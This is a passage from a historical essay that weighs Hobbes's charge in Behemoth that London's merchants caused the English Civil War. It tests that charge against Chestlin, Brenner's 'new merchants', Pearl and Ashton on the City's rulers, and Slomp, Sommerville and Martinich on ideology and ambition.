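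*Persecutio Undecima* (1648), an anonymous tract about Parliament's treatment of the clergy, comes closest among royalist writings to Hobbes's view of trade. Cataloguers attribute it to a minister called Chestlin. He lists eight sorts of people who wanted a Parliament in 1640 for selfish reasons. Courtiers, for example, wanted their rivals' places, and country people hoped to stop paying tithes, the tax that supported the parish clergy. London's trades and companies come last. He writes that they "hoped for some increase of their trading" and that nearly all of them had a petition ready. He adds that the citizens who complained most about monopolies were the greatest monopolists in the kingdom. This is a much milder charge than Hobbes's, since hoping that a Parliament will be good for business is very different from wanting a change of government.

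Chestlin complains that Londoners underpaid their tithes. A statute of Henry VIII set tithes in London at 2s. 9d. for every pound of house rent, or nearly £7 a year on a house let for £50. He says that a trick with double leases cut this to five or ten shillings, and that when the clergy sued for about a shilling in the pound, Londoners called them covetous and shouted "two shillings nine pence" at them in the street. A marginal note lists a "Mr. Chislen" of St Matthew's, Friday Street, among the clergymen whom Parliament had imprisoned. This is probably the author, so he was not a neutral judge of London's motives.

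Two of his details are still useful. He was confident that the Puritans, Protestants who wanted a more thorough reformation of the English Church, were less than a fifth of the City. In Langbourn ward, which had over three hundred householders, they could not muster sixty for a Common Council election. He also reports that some of them asked the elders of the Dutch Church in London how they governed it, and promised to follow their example. This gives a little support to Hobbes's story about imitating the Dutch, although these Londoners wanted to copy a church.

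### Brenner's three groups of merchants

None of these writers distinguished one kind of merchant from another, but Robert Brenner did in *Merchants and Revolution* (1993), which remains the strongest case that some merchants actively made the revolution. He compiled biographies of London's overseas traders, traced their business partnerships and family alliances, and looked for patterns in the signatures on successive petitions to Parliament. Callinicos, in *England's Transition to Capitalism* (1994), summarizes Brenner's finding that the side a merchant took broadly matched what he traded in and on what terms.

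The Merchant Adventurers had a monopoly on exporting half-finished woollen cloth to the Low Countries and Germany, and they dominated the City in the sixteenth century. Brenner counted 25 overseas traders, including 17 Merchant Adventurers, among 38 aldermen between 1555 and 1570. Between 1600 and 1625, 70 of 140 aldermen were overseas traders, but only 30 were exclusively Merchant Adventurers.

The merchants who overtook the cloth-exporting Merchant Adventurers imported currants, silk, spices and other luxuries through the Levant and East India companies, which shared many members. By the end of the 1630s the leaders of these companies were usually richer than the cloth exporters and had replaced them at the top of the City's government. Like the Adventurers, they needed the Crown to keep competitors out. Company rules reserved the trade for "mere merchants", wholesalers who did nothing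 else, and so excluded the shopkeepers, small producers and ship's captains who could have undersold them.

The trade with America was open to newcomers. After the Virginia Company failed in the early 1620s, the company merchants largely withdrew from the colonies. Growing tobacco, and later sugar, required years of investment in plantations, with no monopoly to protect the profits. The outsiders who took over, Brenner's "new merchants", were mostly born outside London and were often younger sons of minor gentry or prosperous farmers. Some began as planters, and others were captains or shopkeepers who wanted to trade without a middleman. By the eve of the war, according to Perry Anderson's review of Brenner in the London Review of Books (1993), only the Levant and East India merchants were richer. Yet the new merchants had little share in running the City. They leaned towards Puritanism and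 did not depend on the king for their living.

### Maurice Thomson and the colonising peers

Maurice Thomson is the central figure in Brenner's account. Born near London in about 1600, the eldest of five brothers, he emigrated to Virginia in his teens. There he became a ship's captain, acquired land and entered the tobacco trade, at about the time Hobbes was attending the Virginia Company's meetings in London. He came home in his mid-twenties, set up slave plantations in the Caribbean, and within ten years was the leading tobacco merchant in the Atlantic. He also shipped provisions to New England, supplied colonial ventures off Honduras, looked for silver in Panama and took part in raids on Venezuela. In the 1640s he and his partners were planting sugar in Barbados and bringing enslaved people from West Africa to grow it.

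This kind of business connected the new merchants with a small group of Puritan peers and gentlemen who had colonial projects of their own. The group included the Earl of Warwick, Lord Saye and Sele, and John Pym, who later led the king's opponents in the Commons. Their ventures included the Bermuda Company and the Providence Island Company, which they founded in 1630 to settle Puritans on an island off Central America. Pym was its treasurer. The group wanted limits on the king's power and a cheap naval war against Spain in the Caribbean. The new merchants wanted the same war, because Spain obstructed their trade, and they had the experience to supply it.

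These companies also brought the king's leading critics together during the years without a Parliament. Chestlin had heard that Saye held secret meetings in a room his servants were forbidden to go near. This is gossip from an enemy, but Chestlin names the same people as Brenner does, Warwick, Saye and Pym.

### From the petition of 1640 to the Irish venture of 1642

In September 1640 Warwick's group asked Charles to call a Parliament, and Thomson took a mass petition from London to the king at York. London then elected four members to the Long Parliament, three of whom Brenner connects with the new merchants. According to Chestlin, the City chose Thomas Soame because he had gone to prison over ship money, Samuel Vassall because he had been obstinate about customs, Matthew Cradock because he stood for "the cause of New-England", and Isaac Pennington because he was known for his religious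 zeal. Only Cradock's reason is colonial, which suggests that the voters cared about things other than the new merchants' trade.

Brenner argues that the new merchants and their allies then helped Pym control Parliament by regulating the flow of City loans, which Parliament needed to pay the Scots, and by organising crowds. He thinks this pressure secured both Strafford's execution and the act that stopped Charles from dissolving Parliament. When the king tried to regain control of the capital in the winter of 1641 to 1642, a Committee of Safety led the City's resistance, and merchants in the American trade were prominent on it.

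The *Mercurius Civicus* letter describes how the lord mayor lost command of the City's militia soon afterwards. According to the letter, Common Council had sat until one o'clock one day in early February 1642 and was ready to go home when John Venn, a London MP, produced an order from the Commons asking whom the City would trust with the militia. The tired members sent in the names of an existing committee, supposing that it would only give advice. They found out later that they had taken command away from the lord mayor, and several aldermen protested. The letter names Venn, Pennington, Vassall and John Fowke as the organisers of the City's revolt. Its writer wanted to show that a few plotters had tricked a loyal City, so the story should be treated with some caution, but it agrees with Brenner's view that a handful of well-connected men did much of the organising.

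That summer, before the war in England began, Thomson helped direct a private expedition by land and sea against the Irish rebels. His associates included Hugh Peter, a Puritan preacher, and Thomas Rainsborough, later a radical colonel in Parliament's army. Anderson treats the expedition as a plundering venture. The same merchants joined Warwick in sending ships to raid Spanish possessions from Venezuela to Guatemala. In both cases private merchants were making war for profit while king and Parliament still argued over who commanded England's soldiers. This is Brenner's best evidence that the merchants had their own aims, because they undertook these ventures without being deceived into them.

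### Commercial policy after 1649

The new merchants moved into Parliament's naval and financial administration when the war began, and took over the customs. In the summer of 1643 they and their allies overreached by pressing for a volunteer army with a more militant command than Parliament's own army had. The volunteer army was never raised, and more conservative men, mostly in domestic trade, then became prominent in the City.

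The new merchants got a second chance in 1648, when royalists rose again and threatened London. Thomson secured the Thames and fetched ships from Holland, while his brother George, a colonel and an MP, helped defend the south bank. In December the army expelled its opponents from Parliament, and in January 1649 the remaining members of the House of Commons had the king executed. The new republic, called the Commonwealth, needed supporters because it had few among the gentry.

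Thomson and his circle soon had charge of the navy, the customs and other taxes. The government's commercial policy over the next four years suited them very well. The government recovered the American and Caribbean colonies that royalist settlers had held, opened up the East India Company, and provided naval escorts for ships trading with the Levant. In 1652 it went to war with the Dutch, their main commercial rivals. Adams (1995), reviewing *Merchants and Revolution*, calls Thomson's influence on this policy extensive. That influence ended in 1653, when Oliver Cromwell dissolved what remained of the Long Parliament. The new merchants protested as a group, and Cromwell shut them out of his counsels.

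A group can benefit from a policy without having caused it. The Commonwealth had its own reasons to recover colonies that royalists held, and with many enemies abroad it would have wanted a strong navy anyway. But Thomson's friends held the relevant offices, so they did more than lobby. None of this shows that they foresaw a republic in 1640, and Brenner's argument does not require that they did.

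### Tax and privilege

Hobbes and Brenner both thought that merchants helped to bring down Charles I. Hobbes blamed merchants in general for hating taxes, but Brenner singled out those who lacked royal privileges and thought that the richest merchants in London usually backed the king.

Brenner's evidence counts against Hobbes's explanation. Customs duties fell directly on merchants, yet in Brenner's account the company merchants generally accepted them. Landowners in the Commons, who did not pay the duties directly, resisted most fiercely because they feared that no property would be secure if the king could tax without consent. The new merchants did not oppose taxation either. They ran customs and excise for the Commonwealth and wanted it to fight expensive wars on their behalf. The Dutch war is also hard to reconcile with Hobbes's belief that Londoners rebelled out of admiration for the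 Low Countries, although they could have admired Dutch success and still fought the Dutch as competitors.

Unlike the dupes in *Behemoth*, Thomson and his partners knew what they wanted and got much of it for a few years. If Brenner is right about them, Hobbes underestimated how much political purpose some merchants had.

### Objections to Brenner

John Morrill, in *Conflict Probable or Inevitable* (1994), calls Brenner's discovery of the new merchants "a major historical recovery". Morrill belonged to the revisionists, historians who since the 1970s had denied that the war had deep social causes, and Brenner had criticised him by name, which gives his praise some weight. But he thinks Brenner's book examines too little of London. Brenner's own figures show overseas traders falling from about two-thirds of the aldermen to half, a decline he does not discuss. Morrill thinks wealth and power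 probably grew fastest among men who combined manufacturing or wholesaling with trade inside England. Brenner also offers no evidence of a similar shift among merchants on Common Council. This is a serious gap, because the king's opponents used Common Council to take over the City.

Chestlin's complaint that the Puritans had taken over nearly all the inland trade supports Morrill here, and the new councillors *Mercurius Civicus* mocks include a tailor, a cutler and a dyer. If such men won the City for Parliament, colonial merchants were at most their leaders.

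Brenner's groups are also less distinct than his argument requires. Vassall made a fortune in the American trade, but the customs duty he refused to pay in 1628 was on currants, a Levant import. And in the late 1620s the company merchants sided with Parliament against the king. Brenner attributes this to the exceptionally incompetent policies of Charles and his favourite, the Duke of Buckingham. He may be right, but this means that dependence on the Crown did not always decide a merchant's politics.

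Morrill also objects that Brenner reduces his merchants' lives to their trading interests and their dealings with the Crown. The most important omission is religion. Vassall and Thomson, whom Adams calls the heroes of the book, had similar businesses and both supported Parliament in 1642, so their trade cannot explain why they parted after 1643. Vassall became a leader of the Presbyterians, who wanted a single national church with strict discipline, while Thomson sided with the Independents, who wanted congregations to govern themselves.

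Brenner answers that religion became so divisive in the autumn of 1641 partly because of events in London. When crowds there began to attack the bishops, many landowners who had disliked bishops decided that bishops helped to keep the lower orders in their place. Fear of the crowd made these landowners royalists. Pym's circle was less afraid because it knew the merchants behind the crowd and expected to manage them.

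This explains some royalists quite well, but it explains the parliamentarians less well. Anderson, who admired the book, observes that it requires a good number of parliamentarians to have liked bishops but given them up to keep popular support, and he doubts that any did. Only a few peers and MPs knew the new merchants, so confidence in managing London's crowds cannot explain why about half of the country's landowners sided with Parliament. Religion had also set off the crises in Scotland and Ireland, and Brenner barely discusses either kingdom.

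Evidence that Thomson and his friends were active is therefore not enough to show that they caused the war. Anderson came close to claiming that they did when he described them as revolutionary bourgeois and gave them "the catalytic role" in turning a parliamentary revolt into an armed one. Wood, in *Capitalism, Merchants and Bourgeois Revolution* (1996), defended Brenner with a more modest claim. She describes the new merchants as a link in an alliance between opposition peers and London radicals. In Brenner's theory, landowners opposed the king because they lived on market rents and had no use for a monarchy that could tax at will. But they had no army, so they could resist him only with allies many of them feared. On this reading, the merchants made the opposition to Charles much harder for him to crush, but they did not create it.

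The smaller claim is easier to defend. The Scottish army would have forced the king to call Parliament in 1640 even if Thomson had stayed in Virginia. In January 1642, however, Parliament's leaders needed armed protection from London, and most Londoners were not committed to a war. Downs argues that historians have been wrong to treat the City as uniformly parliamentarian, and that activists such as Pennington had to work hard to mobilise it. In those conditions, a small, well-connected group could do a great deal to help Parliament hold the capital between January and August, but it had little influence on the gentry of Cheshire or Devon, who also had to choose a side that summer.

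## The view that the City's rulers backed the king until they were removed

Valerie Pearl's *London and the Outbreak of the Puritan Revolution* (1961), on which Brenner and many later historians built, argues that no one could use the City for Parliament until they had taken it from the men who governed it. Because London's men and money had done so much to defeat Charles, earlier historians had assumed that the City's official bodies wanted him defeated. Pearl went through the records of the City, its parishes and most of its livery companies for 1625 to 1643, and concluded that this was wrong. As Christopher Hill summarised her findings in a review for The Spectator (1961), most merchants and craftsmen supported Parliament, but the lord mayors, the aldermen and many common councillors worked contentedly with the king throughout his reign and were still looking for an agreement with him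 in 1640 and 1641.

Robert Ashton (1979) questioned part of this view in *The City and the Court, 1603–1643*, denying that the City's rulers were the king's natural allies. He examined their business dealings with the court and argued that most of the City's elite had been seriously alienated from Charles by 1640.

### What the king could give and take away

The aldermen largely chose their own successors. When a seat fell vacant, the ward nominated four candidates and the sitting aldermen picked one. Pearl thought that the customs farms, monopolies and knighthoods these men got from the Crown kept them loyal even while most Londoners were turning against it.

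The East India Company's minutes for 1640, printed in *A Calendar of the Court Minutes, etc., of the East India Company*, show this dependence in practice. The Company owed more than £250,000 at interest. It wanted the king's help against the Dutch and two English captains, Cobb and Ayres, who had plundered ships in the Red Sea. It could expect little from Parliament, where country gentlemen disliked it as a monopoly that sent English silver abroad. In April, while the Short Parliament was sitting, some shareholders nevertheless proposed a petition to the Commons. The directors consulted Thomas Gardiner, the City's Recorder, or chief legal officer. He told them to consider how the king would take it, and they put off a decision.

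Sir Henry Garway, the lord mayor that year, also sat on the Company's governing committee, and on 5 August he brought it a message from the king's ministers. Charles was short of money and wanted £4,000 of the duties the Company owed him, that day or the next. The money was to go to Sir Paul Pindar, a customs farmer who was about to advance the king a larger sum. The committee replied that Charles owed the Company £4,744 for saltpetre, an ingredient of gunpowder, and offered to pay at once if he deducted this debt from the duties. The Lord Treasurer's secretary agreed.

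### How Charles injured his allies, 1635 to 1640

The worst injury concerned land in Ireland. In 1609 James I had pressed the City to settle English and Scottish tenants in part of Ulster, around Derry and Coleraine. The livery companies did not want the job. The Mercers said that they lived by trade and had no experience of such work. They had to take part anyway, and spent heavily on the scheme for years.

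On 28 February 1635 Star Chamber, a court of the king's councillors and senior judges, found the City guilty of mismanaging the settlement. The City had supposedly built too few houses, brought in too few British tenants, destroyed valuable woods and slipped terms into its charter that the king had not authorised. The court declared the land forfeit and fined the City £70,000. Archer (2013), in *London-Derry Connections*, notes that Charles had presided over the Privy Council's discussion of the case two days earlier. Even Thomas Wentworth, the king's deputy in Ireland and later Earl of Strafford, had advised him not to press his advantage too far. Charles later reduced the fine to £12,000 but kept the land, just when the City might have begun to profit from it. The verdict also came as Londoners faced the first demand for ship money and a proposal to revise their tithes.

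Charles damaged the East India Company in a different way, by licensing a rival. Sir William Courteen, a London merchant, and his partners sent a fleet to trade where the Company was supposed to have a monopoly. When Courteen died in 1636, Charles asked the customs farmers to lend money to his son, with the ships as security. *A Calendar of the Court Minutes* records that some were willing, but others hesitated and suggested offering the fleet to the Company instead. The king was asking one group of merchants who depended on him to finance competition against another. Later he had Pindar and Sir John Wolstenholme, another customs farmer, try to arrange the sale of the younger Courteen's stake to the Company. The Company was still complaining about his voyage in August 1640.

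The Company's attempt to raise new capital suggests that its members did not fully trust the king. Charles had promised in December 1639 to deal with the Company's grievances, and he sent Lord Cottington, one of his ministers, to repeat the promise. On 17 April 1640 the governor told the shareholders he was sorry that they would not rely on it. Subscriptions were small. Shareholders gave other reasons for holding back, such as Dutch attacks on English traders and a plan to change the governor every year, but they would probably have invested more if they had believed that the king would protect their monopoly.

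In 1640 the king also seized the mint at the Tower of London, where merchants and goldsmiths took their gold and silver to be coined. He forced them to lend him part of it. According to a chronology published by the University of Exeter, he kept a third of the bullion for six months. When the East India Company protested that summer about one of the king's schemes for raising money, the Lord Treasurer said that he and others had already tried to talk Charles out of it, but the king had replied that his needs must be met, by this means if there was no other.

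On 21 August the Company offered its stock of pepper for sale at 2s. 1d. a pound for export, payable in four half-yearly instalments. The next day Cottington offered to buy all of it for the king on those terms. The governor was uneasy, because the Company needed the proceeds to pay its creditors. He said that too few committee members were in town to decide, and that shareholders might fear they would not get their money. Cottington called these "panic fears". He offered his own bond as extra security, had written out the names of the other guarantors himself, and promised that the king would look kindly on the Company's request for lower duties.

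The minutes suggest that Charles made the Company an offer it would have found very awkward to refuse, whereas popular accounts say he forced it to sell. He resold the pepper for cash at 1s. 8d. a pound, according to the Encyclopedia of Money's *Seizure of the Mint* (2011). This source is not very reliable, since it says Charles reigned until 1672, but the price it gives for his purchase matches the Company's own. If the resale price is also right, he lost a fifth of the value at once and, on the Company's terms of payment, was in effect borrowing at about 19 per cent a year, when the legal maximum was 8 per cent. He would not have done this if he could still borrow normally.

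Charles had also asked the livery companies for loans that August. Most replied that the Irish settlement had "consumed their stocks". Archer thinks this was an excuse and that the companies were retaliating against Charles for 1635. In November Samuel Vassall, the merchant who had refused to pay customs on currants, told the Commons that the Londonderry business had cost the City £160,000. Vassall opposed the king and may have exaggerated.

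### Whether the alliance survived to 1640

Pearl could accept all this and still hold that the aldermen stayed loyal. Ashton thought the disaffection had gone too deep for that. The evidence from August 1640 supports him up to a point, because a king whose richest subjects will not lend to him during an invasion has clearly lost some of their support. But the livery companies, which refused the loan, included many people outside the governing elite. Pindar was still advancing money that month. The East India Company's directors had many complaints, but they would not take them to the Commons without considering how the king would react.

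Ashton is probably right about the resentment, and Pearl about what the aldermen did next. In 1640 London's voters elected four of the king's opponents to Parliament. This isolated the lord mayor and aldermen, who kept trying to reach an agreement with Charles. Isaac Pennington and his friends gave them a new reason to want one by sending mass petitions to Parliament through the City's MPs instead of through the lord mayor and Common Council, as they were supposed to. When the City's official leaders attached political conditions to loans for Parliament, Pennington found lenders himself and attached different conditions. By the autumn of 1641 the aldermen's authority was in danger, and the king may have seemed the safer choice, even though he had treated them badly.

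Neither historian's account fits very well with Hobbes's explanation that merchants turned against the king because they hated taxes. The City had to pay ship money, but its rulers and the chartered companies complained most that Charles had taken back land, licensed a competitor and held on to other people's silver. They needed a king who kept to his own grants, and some of them had made their fortunes by collecting taxes for him.

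### The king's welcome, November 1641

When Charles came back from Scotland on 25 November 1641, the City gave him a magnificent reception. The new lord mayor, Sir Richard Gurney, rode out with the aldermen to meet him near Kingsland, and Charles knighted both Gurney and Gardiner, the Recorder. The livery companies lined the streets as far as Temple Bar, and the royal family dined at the Guildhall. *England's Comfort, and London's Joy* describes innumerable spectators and boys clinging to the trees like bees. Because the pamphlet was published to celebrate the occasion, it is better evidence of what Gurney arranged than of what the crowd thought.

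During the visit Charles promised to give back the City's Irish land, but Ulster was in revolt by then, and he admitted that the land was "no great gift" until he had recovered it. The Commons had already condemned the Star Chamber verdict in August. Clarendon thought the promise failed because Londoners credited it to Parliament's power and remembered who had taken the land from them. Even so, the City's leaders and the court were getting on better. The Battlefields Trust's *London and the Outbreak of the Civil War* says that the king's opponents had already tried and failed to win control of Common Council through elections.

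### From the December elections to the five members

On 21 December 1641, voters in most wards replaced their sitting councillors. According to the royalist *Mercurius Civicus* letter of 1643, the councillors' opponents had called them lukewarm about religion and too ready to lend money to the court, and had accused many of them of supporting a petition in favour of bishops. The letter mocks the new men's trades, but Hill, following Pearl, describes the men as people of respectable standing who were just less rich than the old rulers.

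By custom the new councillors could not take their seats until 10 January. According to the letter, John Fowke, a merchant who had lost heavily when the king seized his goods, brought them to a meeting on 31 December anyway. Gurney had called the meeting so that a messenger from the king could ask the City to prevent further riots. The older members objected, but dropped the matter out of respect for the king's message.

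Fowke and the others came again on 5 January, when Charles arrived at the Guildhall to ask for the five members. Fowke spoke to the king about fears, jealousies and the privileges of Parliament. Charles answered that the accused men would have a fair trial, but that he could not be safe while they were free. According to the letter, people had cheered him on the way in. As he left they shouted "Privileges of Parliament", crowded around his coach and took hold of it, and a woman later tore Gurney's chain of office from his neck. The writer detested these people, but he also wanted to show that the City was loyal at heart, so he may have partly invented the change of mood.

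The five members were hiding in Coleman Street, where Pennington lived. On 11 January, less than seven weeks after the banquet at the Guildhall, they returned to Westminster by river while eight companies of the City's trained bands marched to protect them. Sir Simonds D'Ewes, an MP who was there, put their number at 2,400.

### The militia committee and the end of Gurney's mayoralty

As lord mayor, Gurney could still summon the trained bands. According to the History of London's *London during the English Civil War*, Parliament had to remove that power because he supported the king. The change was quite legalistic. In February, the month of the confused vote on the militia committee, Common Council also enlarged the force to 8,000 men. In March Parliament's militia ordinance put the trained bands under the committee, and both Houses approved the committee's members on the 29th.

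The same popular history is not quite right to call all the committee's members radicals. Among the members, Downs names Sir John Gayer, an alderman who had helped to run the East India Company, and Sir Jacob Gerard, and considers both fairly moderate. They stopped taking part, and Common Council replaced them in September.

Some citizens petitioned Parliament in February against the new arrangement. In March Common Council replied with its own petition, which called theirs false and seditious and said that the City was "very glad of, and thankfull for" the militia ordinance. Library cataloguers list Gurney, the lord mayor, as an author of this petition, presumably because he presided over the council. He opposed the ordinance, which took away the lord mayor's power.

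That summer Gurney had the king's commission of array, an order to raise troops, proclaimed in the City. Parliament impeached him, removed him from office and sent him to the Tower. On 16 August it made Pennington lord mayor, six days before Charles raised his standard at Nottingham.

Whether to call all this a capture is debatable. The December elections were the ordinary annual ones, and if most citizens preferred the new men, the corporation's politics had changed through its usual process. Seating them early was irregular, and the militia vote may have been a trick. Gurney's removal was different because Parliament, an outside body, imposed it. In *Michael Sturza. The London Revolution 1640–1643*, a review of a Marxist account that draws heavily on Pearl and Brenner, Capp (2023) accepts that the City's radicals were crucial in these years but thinks Sturza exaggerates their numbers and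 militancy. He also notes that they were losing their hold on the City's government by 1643.

### What is left of Hobbes's charge

Hobbes wrote that the king's enemies had "the command of the purses" of London. Pearl's research is compatible with this, since people can control money without its owner's agreement, but it contradicts his later claim that great capital cities must side with rebels because merchants are naturally hostile to taxes. If that were true, Pennington would not have needed to win an election, and Parliament would not have needed to depose a lord mayor. In 1641 the richest merchants were among the Londoners least likely to rebel. Hill also saw signs that lesser citizens in some other towns had to overthrow their rulers before those towns joined Parliament. If so, the same objection applies to Hobbes's other "great towns of trade".

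London's government feasted the king in November 1641 and was preparing to fight him by August 1642, though the city was about as rich at both dates. Its wealth is therefore very weak evidence of which side the owners of that wealth wanted. Finding that out requires knowing who controlled the corporation at a given moment, and whether individual citizens gave their money freely after control of it changed.

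A chartered body could also change sides without anyone taking it over. Downs cites the Royal College of Physicians, which owed many of its privileges to the Crown and was at best lukewarm about Parliament when the war began. By the end of 1643 it firmly supported Parliament and was providing care for parliamentary troops, although some members remained royalists. A body that depends on privileges has good reason to please whoever can protect them. This makes the aldermen's loyalty to Charles look less like a matter of principle, and it suggests that Parliament's control of the capital would in time win over some of the king's old allies.

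Hobbes could still rely on his point in *Leviathan* about oversized towns, since a town that can pay for an army is dangerous whoever controls it. Charles had a friendly lord mayor in November 1641, but this did not help him because the voters could change Common Council in a day. Hobbes could add that Pennington's party won because the country had two authorities. According to the *Mercurius Civicus* letter, whenever Gurney's side blocked them, one of the City's MPs would arrive with an order from the Commons. Under a single undisputed sovereign, there would have been no rival authority to issue such orders.

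This is a good reply, and I think the events of that winter support it better than they support any of his claims about merchants' characters.

But that is no longer an accusation against the merchants, since a town that is dangerous because of its size would be just as dangerous if all its merchants were honest, loyal and happy to pay taxes.

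## The view that belief and ambition came first and money followed

Two scholars who introduced modern reprints of Tönnies's edition thought that Hobbes did not consider economic interests most important. Maurice Goldsmith wrote in the late 1960s that for Hobbes the causes of the rebellion were "neither economic nor social; they were ideological". He read *Behemoth* as Hobbes's science of politics applied to history, and thought it traced the war to people's passions. In the 1650s James Harrington had explained the war by a change in who owned the land, but Goldsmith noted that Hobbes saw no such change.

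Stephen Holmes (1990), in his *Introduction* to the Chicago reprint, agreed that Hobbes's causes were not economic. In his view, Hobbes blamed the war less on economic interests than on the stubborn irrationality of the main actors. Slomp quotes his remark that many people in *Behemoth* cannot calculate at all and are "stupidly indifferent to self-preservation".

Holmes's description fits Hobbes's merchants badly. Hobbes complains that they do little but calculate all day. They misjudge what it costs to be defended, but they care a great deal about their money.

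Goldsmith's word "ideological" fits the towns better, though not perfectly. When Hobbes lists London among the culprits, he does accuse the towns of holding an opinion, but it is an opinion about how to get rich.

### Slomp on ambition, greed and ignorance

Slomp gives the fullest account of how these motives fit together. She starts from chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, where Hobbes says that people fight for gain, safety and reputation, and asks how he treated each motive when he wrote about a real war.

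The desire for reputation turns into ambition, which Slomp defines as the wish to rule other people. Ambition drives the leaders of the rebellion, but they are few, and Hobbes says that ambition "can do little without hands" (p. 70). Slomp finds three reasons why the leaders gained followers. The leaders hid their motives, which are hard to detect in anyone. Most people did not know why they owed the king obedience. And the leaders controlled the meaning of words, so that "delinquent", for example, meant only a man whom Parliament wanted to hurt (p. 69).

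Greed is the strongest passion in the followers. Hobbes finds it in the soldiers of every army, in the common people, in tradesmen and merchants, and in the Scots, who handed the king over to Parliament's commissioners on payment of £200,000 (p. 134). Slomp recognises that the division between leaders and followers is not strict. The Presbyterian ministers wanted riches as well as power (p. 159), and members of the Rump, the part of the Commons left sitting after the army's purge of 1648, gave one another money and royalists' estates (p. 164).

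Slomp also distinguishes two roles of money that Hobbes conflates. Money is a motive when people act to get or keep it, and a means when they use it to get something else they want. She finds money as a motive mainly in the first two dialogues, where Hobbes explains why people took sides, and money as a means mainly in the last two, where the richer side tends to win. A soldier's pay, for example, is both his motive for fighting and his general's means of getting him to fight.

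Hobbes presents merchants both as people who wanted to keep their money and as the source of an army's pay. To show that money motivated them, he would have to know what they wanted. He could show that money funded Parliament's army just by establishing that Parliament received it, even if the people who gave it hated doing so.

Slomp's point that greed did harm only because people were ignorant also applies to ambition. She thinks that in Hobbes's account everyone, from the common people to the king, failed to see that a sovereign must command the soldiers. In *Leviathan* the fear of death inclines people to make peace, but in *Behemoth* fear does not prevent the war because people are afraid of the wrong things. Some fear damnation more than the king's punishments, and merchants fear a tax more than the collapse of the government that protects them.

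In *Hobbes, Behemoth, Church-State Relations, and Political Obligation* (2003), Johann Sommerville responds to Deborah Baumgold's argument that Hobbes explained the war by self-interest and not by ideas. Sommerville accepts this for the hypocritical leaders, but thinks that false ideas deceived their followers. He also mentions Robert Kraynak's view that the fundamental cause was intellectual vanity, which would be a motive of educated men and hardly of wool merchants.

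*Behemoth* supports both Slomp and Sommerville. B says that subjects will hardly fight with courage against their consciences, however much money a king has. A replies that a king with money will always have the larger party. But a few pages later B says that almost all the citizens of London were devoted to the Presbyterians (p. 23), and A does not correct him. Perhaps Hobbes thought that poor men enlisted for pay while townspeople believed the sermons. In either case, the leaders needed both groups. Ingrid Creppell (*Filozofski vestnik*, special issue, 2003) points out that the state would not have broken down if the common people had refused to go along, and that Hobbes did not think winning them over was automatic. He shows rival groups competing for their opinions.

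### How much space merchants get

In Tönnies's edition, the first dialogue, where Hobbes sets out most of his causes, fills nearly sixty pages. About sixteen of these (pp. 5 to 21) cover the Pope and the Catholic clergy, including a first account of why popes encouraged universities. About five pages cover the Presbyterians and their preaching. Another four or so, from p. 40, cover the universities and their use of Aristotle, and speaker A returns to the universities at the end, when he explains how to prevent another rebellion. Apart from passing references to Londoners' religion and to riots, Hobbes gives the trading towns three sentences, about 160 words in all, on the purses of London, the Dutch example and the vices that preachers overlooked.

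Merchants also appear in only a few short passages of the later dialogues, while the second dialogue spends several pages on the priests of ancient Egypt and Ethiopia alone. In one story there, Ethiopian priests have a custom of ordering kings to kill themselves, until King Ergamenes kills the priests instead. Hobbes suggests that Charles could have prevented much bloodshed by killing the seditious Presbyterian ministers, but he never proposes anything similar for merchants. Elsewhere, as Sommerville notes, he says that a ruler should execute people only for crimes that are already capital.

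Page counts are a rough measure, because they also reflect what Hobbes enjoyed attacking. The first dialogue gives English Catholics more pages than anyone else, although they did not lead the rebellion and most parliamentarians were their enemies. Sommerville thinks this was a tactic, in which Hobbes began with the principles of a group his readers already disliked and then argued that the Protestant dissenters shared them.

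But Hobbes also ranks the culprits directly. On p. 159 he writes that the mischief "proceeded wholly from the Presbyterian preachers". He cannot have meant "wholly" literally, since he had listed seven sorts of people who corrupted the nation, but he would not have chosen the word if he had thought merchants equally to blame. Goldsmith and Holmes are therefore right about his emphasis.

### Whether the king's poverty was a cause

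They are less clearly right about money. A shortage of money could have been necessary for the war without giving anyone a reason to fight. Much of the first dialogue reads this way. After hearing the list of culprits, B remarks that with such a people the king is "already ousted of his government" before anyone takes up arms. When B later asks how Parliament dared to begin a war against a king with a navy, trained soldiers and stores of ammunition, A answers that preachers and politicians had already turned the men in charge of these against the king. A adds only afterwards that the king could get no money except from Parliament. Even so, A thinks that Parliament would never have fought if Charles had not imposed the prayer book on the Scots.

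In other passages, A says that the Scots made their covenant against bishops partly because they were confident that Charles could not raise an army without calling a Parliament, or because his English opponents had assured them of it. After the first Scottish war, he says, the same Englishmen worked for a second, so that the king would have to buy Parliament's help "at no less a price than sovereignty itself". If this is true, Charles's enemies started the trouble partly because they knew he was poor, although his poverty was not their goal.

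Hobbes offers no proof of this plot, and his "or" suggests he was guessing. The passage still shows he thought an empty treasury could encourage rebellion.

Hobbes's comparison with earlier reigns supports the same point. He says that ambitious ministers were already preaching in the market towns under Elizabeth I, but seldom told people they were oppressed, for fear of her. The people were no better informed then, since B says that the common people "have been, and always will be, ignorant" of their duty. Ambition and ignorance had therefore existed for decades without a civil war. If money counts as a mere condition because kings had been short of it before, ignorance must count as one too. Goldsmith could reply that sixty years of preaching had changed what people believed, which is probably what Hobbes thought. But Hobbes also thought that Charles could not frighten his opponents as Elizabeth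 had, and lack of money was one reason.

Hobbes explains Henry VIII's ability to throw off the Pope without a successful rebellion partly by property. In his account, Henry gave the revenues of the abbeys to the leading gentlemen of every county, who then had to support him to keep them. Charles had no such revenues to give. Hobbes also cites new religious opinions and Henry's severity, but his point about the abbeys is hard to reconcile with the idea that economic interests did not matter to him. He seems to have thought that opinions decided whom people would obey, and that a ruler with enough money could influence those opinions or survive them.

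### Martinich on the wrongly accused clergy

Preachers may come first in Hobbes's account, but A. P. Martinich (2003) argues in *Presbyterians in Behemoth* that Hobbes was wrong about them. The error cannot have come from Heath's chronicle, because Heath declined to rank the war's causes, saying they were too many and too uncertain. Hobbes's list of culprits, including the trading towns, was therefore his own.

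Martinich's argument depends on what a Presbyterian was. The Puritans of 1640 followed Calvin's theology, wanted plain services and a national church, and denied that bishops ruled by divine right. A Presbyterian also wanted to replace bishops with a hierarchy of elected assemblies, from each congregation up to a national body. Hardly anyone in England was asking for this in 1640. The Elizabethan movement for it had collapsed before the queen died and did not revive under James I. The minister Richard Baxter, who lived through the war, recalled that presbytery was "but a stranger here".

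English Presbyterianism grew up after the fighting had started. In 1643 Parliament was losing and needed the Scottish army, and the Scots wanted the English Church reformed in return. Parliament summoned about 120 clergymen to an assembly at Westminster to advise it on the Church, but gave them no share in civil government. More than thirty stayed away out of loyalty to the king. Most of those who came disliked the existing bishops but had not settled on a replacement, and a majority did not support the Presbyterian system until 1644.

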